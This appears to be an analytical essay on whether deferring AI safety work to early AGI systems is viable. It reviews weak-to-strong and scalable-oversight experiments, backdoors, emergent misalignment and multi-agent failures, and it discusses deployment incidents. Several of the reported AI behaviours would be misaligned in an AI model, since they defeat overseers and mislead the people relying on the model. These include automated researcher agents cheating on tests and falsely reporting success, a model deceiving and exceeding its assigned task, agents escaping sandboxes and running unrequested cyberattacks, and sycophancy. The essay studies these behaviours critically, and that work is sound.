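Financial evidence gives some support to Erdil's argument. Sales of computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. The boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

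However, share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and capability can keep rising while prices fall. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a market drop in the same weeks that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. A financing crisis would also take time to affect research, because developers could keep using the chips they already had. If chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, ending all growth in chips would halve its pace, and algorithms would have to improve twice as fast to restore it. That faster improvement might not last if researchers need more and more chips for experiments.

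The results in mathematics are strong evidence that current methods have not reached their limit. Patel argues that they also show what will happen to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want a method that works and don't need a theory of why it works. Persistence and wide reading might be enough to find many such methods.

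This reply is plausible, but checking a proof takes little work, whereas checking a training method can take a large experiment. Erdil notes that most important software advances seem to work only at large scale, so AI could not confirm them with small tests. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, and calls the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". So a stall in the next year or two looks unlikely for AI research tasks with checkable results, but the evidence that AI will soon master other tasks is much weaker.

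### What a stall would mean for deferral

If progress stalls before early AGI, there will be no early AGI systems to deploy for deferral. If investment collapsed in 2028 and AI stayed only slightly better than it is now for ten years, researchers would gain time, but they would spend it on systems that may not show the faults of stronger ones. They might also lose much of their funding, because the companies that pay for a lot of safety research depend on the same investors. Criminals could still use the existing models throughout.

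Deferral would work best if progress stalled after early AGI, because researchers would have capable systems and years to study them. Erdil expects something fairly close to this. He thinks rapid acceleration will need more chips and data as well as more research, so it cannot begin until AI has automated much of the economy. If early AGI arrived in 2030 and that automation took until 2040, the company with five years of safety work would finish with five years to spare. But Erdil expects an economic explosion eventually, and by then society would depend heavily on AI and find it hard to stop.

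Slow adoption alone would not have the same benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and if so, slow adoption gives society time to respond. But a company can use a model for its own research before hospitals or law firms adopt it, and an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox before it had any customers. For dangers that begin inside a laboratory, the gap can close while most of the economy has barely changed.

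If progress does not stall, the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues leave almost no gap between their two milestones. Both could fall within 2027, so a company that began its five years of safety work at the first would still have more than four years of work left at the second. They conclude that the industry should pause and that governments should then negotiate an international agreement. Even by Erdil's estimate, a developer that counts on a stall accepts about a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

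Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts are more useful for planning than for predicting when AGI will arrive. Hardly any AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody knows which methods are reliable. They recommend preparing for several scenarios and agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The two measures may not match exactly, but if Claude's share kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027.

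## Experiments on whether alignment carries over to stronger systems

A long gap between early and dangerous systems helps only if the methods developers work out on the early ones still work on the dangerous ones. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, so researchers test it on the models they have. They align a model, or have it supervise another, then check whether the result holds on a stronger model or in a situation the training didn't cover. The researchers know the right answers, so they can see when supervision has failed, which people supervising a superhuman system often could not do.

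### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies align models largely by having people rate their output, which stops working once people can't judge that output. For example, a superhuman model might write a million lines of complicated code, and nobody could tell whether it was safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

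The larger model might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Or the labels might show it which task to do, and it would then do the task with what it already knew. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student gets 75 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 90 percent. The PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

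Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the teacher was very small, they recovered only about a quarter, which Burns and colleagues raised to nearly 80 percent by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent from teachers close to their own size and almost nothing from the smallest ones. When predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent, and almost never more than 20 percent even when the teacher was nearly as large. This result is the most worrying because companies use such predictions to align their models.

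Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of what supporters of deferral propose. They had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, rather than having the small model teach a very large one directly. This helped a great deal in chess, only a little on the language tasks, and not at all on the preference task. That makes sense, because the gap between teacher and student had been the main problem only in chess. Gradual progress would therefore make supervision easier for some kinds of task but not others.

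A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In the example above, a PGR of 0.8 would give the student a score of 84 percent, so it would be wrong 16 percent of the time instead of 10. The experiment is also easier than the real problem in at least two ways. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of the tasks done well, whereas no text shows how to do a task at a superhuman level. A superhuman model will also probably be very good at predicting how people judge things, so it could learn to imitate its supervisors' answers, mistakes included, more easily than GPT-4 could learn a small model's mistakes.

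Theorists have since tried to explain when the student can surpass its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective, and warns against training the strong model for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen that when the gap was large, students improved at first and then got worse as they absorbed their teacher's errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a much simpler kind of model. It finds that the student's error cannot fall faster than the teacher's as data grows if the teacher is tuned as well as possible, but often can if the teacher is badly tuned. Some of the gains in experiments may therefore come from correcting faults that a better teacher would not have had.

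A weak supervisor may also do better by commenting on a strong model's answers than by labelling or judging them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model that receives such comments improves on both reasoning and alignment benchmarks. A comment can be useful even if the critic couldn't have solved the problem, much as an editor can spot a gap in a physicist's argument. But the comments must not mislead, and that becomes harder to ensure as the tasks get harder.

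### How supervision scales with the gap

None of this accounts for a strong system that tries to defeat its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models compete in four simulated games in which one side tried to get past the other's oversight. They used the results to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each overseer, once trusted, supervised a somewhat stronger system. They set the gap between the first overseer and the final system at 400 points on the rating scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

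With the best number of steps, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time in the other three. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Every step in a chain has to work, so if each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The games were between models that are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real oversight. The difference between games is more useful. In debate, better models became better judges but not more persuasive debaters, so developers may be able to choose forms of oversight in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

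Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much more work it takes to keep a larger model equally safe. The proposed formula is

B = a × N^α

where *B* is the work needed to hold one kind of fault at a fixed level, *N* is the size of the model and *a* is a constant. If α is below 1, the work grows more slowly than the model. With an α of 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times the work. With an α of 0.89, it needs nearly eight times.

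Canale set out the analysis in advance and ran it on open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For truthfulness, α was −0.05, so larger models needed no more work than small ones. It was 0.48 for what models said about their own dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though the sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Canale also planted a hidden fault that appeared only in response to a trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but when the trainer didn't, the fault survived at four of the five model sizes. Canale draws no conclusion about frontier models, but the results suggest that alignment doesn't become uniformly harder or easier as models grow, and that it matters a great deal whether developers know which fault they are looking for.

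### Narrow training that spoils broad behaviour

Further training of the same model can also undo its alignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026, first released in 2025). The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they have demonstrated it in four major families of open-weight models.

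In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave no misaligned answers on a test before training on risky financial data, but gave them 40.7 percent of the time afterwards. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the rate only to 20.8 percent.

Larger models seem more vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models trained on insecure code and finds a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the damage to its alignment. The smallest models barely changed, while the largest, with 671 billion parameters, changed most. However, one model with 20 billion parameters became better aligned, and the correlation comes mainly from a few models with more than 200 billion. Still, a developer who had tested only small models would probably have decided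 that training on the insecure code was harmless.

This result counts against the learning claim because small models showed no sign of the problem that appeared in large ones. It also partly supports the claim, because the large models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so researchers found the problem while they could study it safely. OpenAI and MIRI disagree about whether the next such fault will also appear below the dangerous level, and one favourable case cannot settle that.

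A misaligned model can pass its misalignment on to another model that trains on its output. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that this happened even after researchers removed material with known negative associations. Developers already use models to prepare training data for their successors, so undetected misalignment in an early system could reach later ones without anyone seeing anything wrong in the data.

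### Agents in groups

An early AGI would probably run in many copies, and companies already use teams of AI agents. But developers mostly align and test one agent at a time. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 examine how several agents that behave well alone behave when they work together.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 people, which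 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how many cases to miss.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, a program from a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. A developer who tested only the two weaker models and assumed that stronger ones would behave the same way would have badly underestimated the gap.

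The opposite happened on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. The size of the problem therefore depended on the task as well as the model, and a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they noticed. These three differences statistically explained 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender task they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

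Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It also nearly closed the gap on the recommender, except for Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. Supporters of deferral hope to learn simple, practical lessons like this from early systems. So far, this one covers only Anthropic's models.

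The agents in that study shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, and the users had to share something. The paper tested 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, researchers shared a limited computing budget, and in another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table compares a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best possible result.

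| Setting | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, each patient's facts given in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

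The reasons for failure varied by task. In the shared-budget task, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the clinic task, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about a patient but didn't book the appointment. In the group-order task, agents often paid before reading a message that would have changed the order.

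Paliskara and colleagues found a fix for each problem, but a fix from one setting didn't always work in another, even with the same models. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference to group meals and trips. A software rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages did help there. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of a single agent.

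Most of these are coordination failures and don't show that the agents had bad aims, but some of the behaviour is closer to misalignment. In 58 percent of the group orders and bookings by Opus 5 teams, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person. However, Opus 5 itself judged whether the claims were unfounded, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

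If people cannot supervise much stronger systems with present methods, early systems might help them find better methods. In the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong student, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. The study used the same measure as Burns and colleagues but much smaller models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters.

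The agents developed their methods on data about which chat answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming problems. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they note that the agents' methods tend to rely on peculiarities of the data and models used to develop them.

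The agents also cheated. Some found patterns in the mathematics problems that gave away the answers, and some worked out hidden test answers from the scores they received. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers could recognise the cheating because the task had correct answers to compare with. In research without such answers, they might mistake a trick like this for a discovery.

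*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten faults for which benchmarks already exist, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. The best method for each fault closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) of the distance to a perfect score. All ten methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

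The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, after about six hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Perhaps more surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

The part of the study closest to deferral used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best data had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent. Some models behave differently when they appear to be tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue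 in real use. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any data that made the model more aware of being tested.

This is good evidence that a model can help align a slightly better one, but the step was very small. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one doubling of the efficiency of AI algorithms corresponds to about 4.5 points, so the step was less than half a doubling. There might be ten doublings between early AGI and a dangerous system. The stronger model had also already received some alignment training, and the study didn't test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

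About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. These include faults that people discover only when a system is in use.

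### Whether alignment research can safely be automated

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes perhaps the best case for using early systems to align later ones. It centers on an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then help them do the rest much faster. It might also succeed where people alone would fail.

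The argument shows that this route is at least as feasible as relying on human researchers alone, but not that it is as safe, because developers could believe they had built such a researcher when they hadn't. Carlsmith accepts this, and much of the essay is about how the plan could fail.

One danger is that people can't tell good alignment research from bad. An AI might flatter its reviewers' opinions or exploit the way they score its work. Carlsmith thinks the danger depends on the type of research. Some work aims to improve a metric, and some resembles ordinary science, where experiments correct mistakes. Conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as good evidence that a superintelligence is safe, is more like philosophy. People can check it only by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of doing that well. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use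 that work to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

Another danger is scheming: an AI that secretly pursues power could sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. Perhaps the systems that developers need won't scheme, or developers will detect and prevent it. Otherwise they would have to get good research out of an AI that was working against them, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary". The plan could also fail because a company doesn't give it enough time, staff or chips. Carlsmith has no clever answer to that and still considers it extremely important to hold back capabilities.

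Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also slows capability research, which gives companies good reason to solve the problem. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, replies that companies can always fall back on objective measures of capability, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment has no such measure, so it may be harder to automate no matter how much effort people put in.

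Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could end in catastrophe even if no AI schemes. They worry that automated research would produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. Like Wentworth, they expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time.

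They also worry that results from many copies of one model are not independent. Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5 percent chance of being false, the risk is at least 5 percent. Later work would expose the false assumption in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover it only on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

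The experiments so far fit both sides of this argument. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study succeeded on faults that have benchmarks, which is where Carlsmith expected automation to work first. No comparable experiment shows agents doing conceptual work well, and the 60 percent agreement with experienced researchers in the *TASTE* study of safety proposals is not encouraging. An automated research programme would also be a team of agents, and if they checked less carefully than a single agent would, as agents in a team did on the sepsis task, they might miss the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

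How much time automation saves depends on how much of the work is conceptual. Suppose AI makes experimental alignment research ten times faster but doesn't speed up conceptual research at all. If one of the company's five years of safety work is conceptual, the work takes about 17 months, and the company could finish in time even if dangerous systems arrived after 18 months. If two of the five years are conceptual, the work takes about 28 months, and the company would finish about ten months too late.

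## What deployment has revealed, case by case

The alignment experiments mostly concern faults that researchers already know how to test for. Supporters of deferral expect public use to reveal the others. Developers have now released, withdrawn and shelved enough models for us to check whether public use does reveal them, and whether developers could still withdraw a model once a fault appeared.

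### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse and publish a much smaller version. By May, according to MIT Technology Review, it had switched to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying them with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

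| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full GPT-2 model but thought that a research partner's findings, or misuse of the half-size model, might change that plan. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But people found the full model's text barely more credible than the half-size model's, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", so it published the full model in November.

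The lack of evidence of misuse is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had weak tools for finding it and acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Its detector recognised about 95 percent of the text written by the full GPT-2 model. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing, and one in every 100 posts on a website comes from GPT-2. Among a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

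Most of what OpenAI learned about GPT-2's possible harms came from research partners, who could study the full model before its release. A company can arrange that kind of access without publishing anything. But public use did reveal an early sign of the coding ability that now speeds up AI research. By August, outsiders had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed programmers' code.

OpenAI could stop between stages, but it could not take back a version it had published. Its control over the technology was also temporary. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model five times as large, although nobody had yet published one the size of the full GPT-2. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its initial caution to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. As far as anyone knows, GPT-2 did little harm, so the nine months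 of caution probably didn't prevent much, though they also had little downside.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

ChatGPT had much larger effects, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected. In November 2022, the company introduced it as a free research preview for collecting feedback. The underlying model was only a modest advance on ones OpenAI was already selling to programmers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to learn about its model, but public use mainly revealed the demand for such a product. Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots within four months.

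Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) hints at what might have happened if ChatGPT had not been released. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude in 2023, after the public had access to models closer to it in ability. Defenders of ChatGPT's release can point out that a rival already had a comparable model, though critics can answer that the rival had chosen not to release it until ChatGPT was out.

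OpenAI ran ChatGPT on computers it controlled, so it could have switched the service off at any time. But investors would still have known how popular it was. A developer that can withdraw a system may still be unable to undo the effect of its release on the pace of development.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, public use exposed a fault in GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. An update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

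OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and the age of its data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

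The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, the company released it because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

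Users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but better testing could probably have done so earlier. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the problem for a while, and nobody had built a test for it that could block a release. The trial with real users was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over behavioural problems, even when its measurements look good.

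Public use has a greater advantage over testing when faults are rare. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of showing it. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily, although someone would still have to recognise them.

Developers can also learn about people from deployment. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, but learning it through deployment put users at some risk. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

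### A recall by government order

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both were versions of the same system. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and added strong safeguards to Fable 5 so that the public could use it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours that the company's staff, outside organisations and government testers spent trying to break those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought narrower tricks were unavoidable, and planned to detect and fix them as they appeared.

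Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

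The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. The government feared that hostile groups would get past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but no new danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders could not easily weigh it against the government's reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*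 (2026) notes that the government had not published its order. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

To fix this, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It now blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. A developer that responds to every newly discovered trick this way will gradually make its product less useful, which gives it a commercial reason to stop.

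This was the fullest test so far of whether anyone can undo a release. On the day it received the order, Anthropic removed a model that it had made available to hundreds of millions of people. But Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker models that could identify the same vulnerabilities, came from Moonshot, a company known for open-weight models, which no government order can recall.

The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic objected that a ban on any model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It has since begun drafting a common scale with other companies. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Supporters of deferral hope that institutions will learn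 in this way while mistakes still do little harm. In this case the harm was fairly small, with two products unavailable for nineteen days.

### Faults that appeared before release

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes cyberattacks that a group of OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026 and that nobody had asked for (Amodei, 2026). The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No released product was involved, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the attack happened during testing.

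The agents harmed Hugging Face during what OpenAI considered a test, before it had put the model on sale. A developer that counted on deployment to reveal danger, and waited for customers to report such behaviour, would have found out too late.

Still, OpenAI learned about the fault without anyone being hurt and with little economic damage. It used its two-week pause in some frontier training to strengthen model isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Axios reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also escaped their sandboxes during internal tests, and that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests.

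Amodei's interpretation partly supports deferral. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show these faults, so researchers can study them. This fits the learning claim, since a serious fault appeared in a system too weak to cause a catastrophe. But Amodei also worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and so now wants companies to slow down. If that estimate is right, the warning came only about a year before the danger.

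OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models also followed internal tests. In August, the company could not rule out that the first of them, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model in stages in September, much as it had released GPT-2, but this time the stages limited who could use the model and for what. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), selected organisations received it first, then paying customers, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. Because the model ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could have reversed any of these stages.

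OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

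Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. This counts against the learning claim, because OpenAI had just tightened its alignment training and the next model in the series still got worse. It is also encouraging, because the company caught the problem in its own tests, without help from the public.

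A decision not to release a model is the easiest kind to reverse, and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have delayed OpenAI by only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. But the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't know whether the tests overstated the danger or missed something worse.

### A release that nobody can reverse

Moonshot had to be more careful than OpenAI with its own autumn release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open-weight models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping the model's general programming skills.

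Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training reduced its hacking ability only slightly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of the new model trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent. Removing the material therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking probably depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep.

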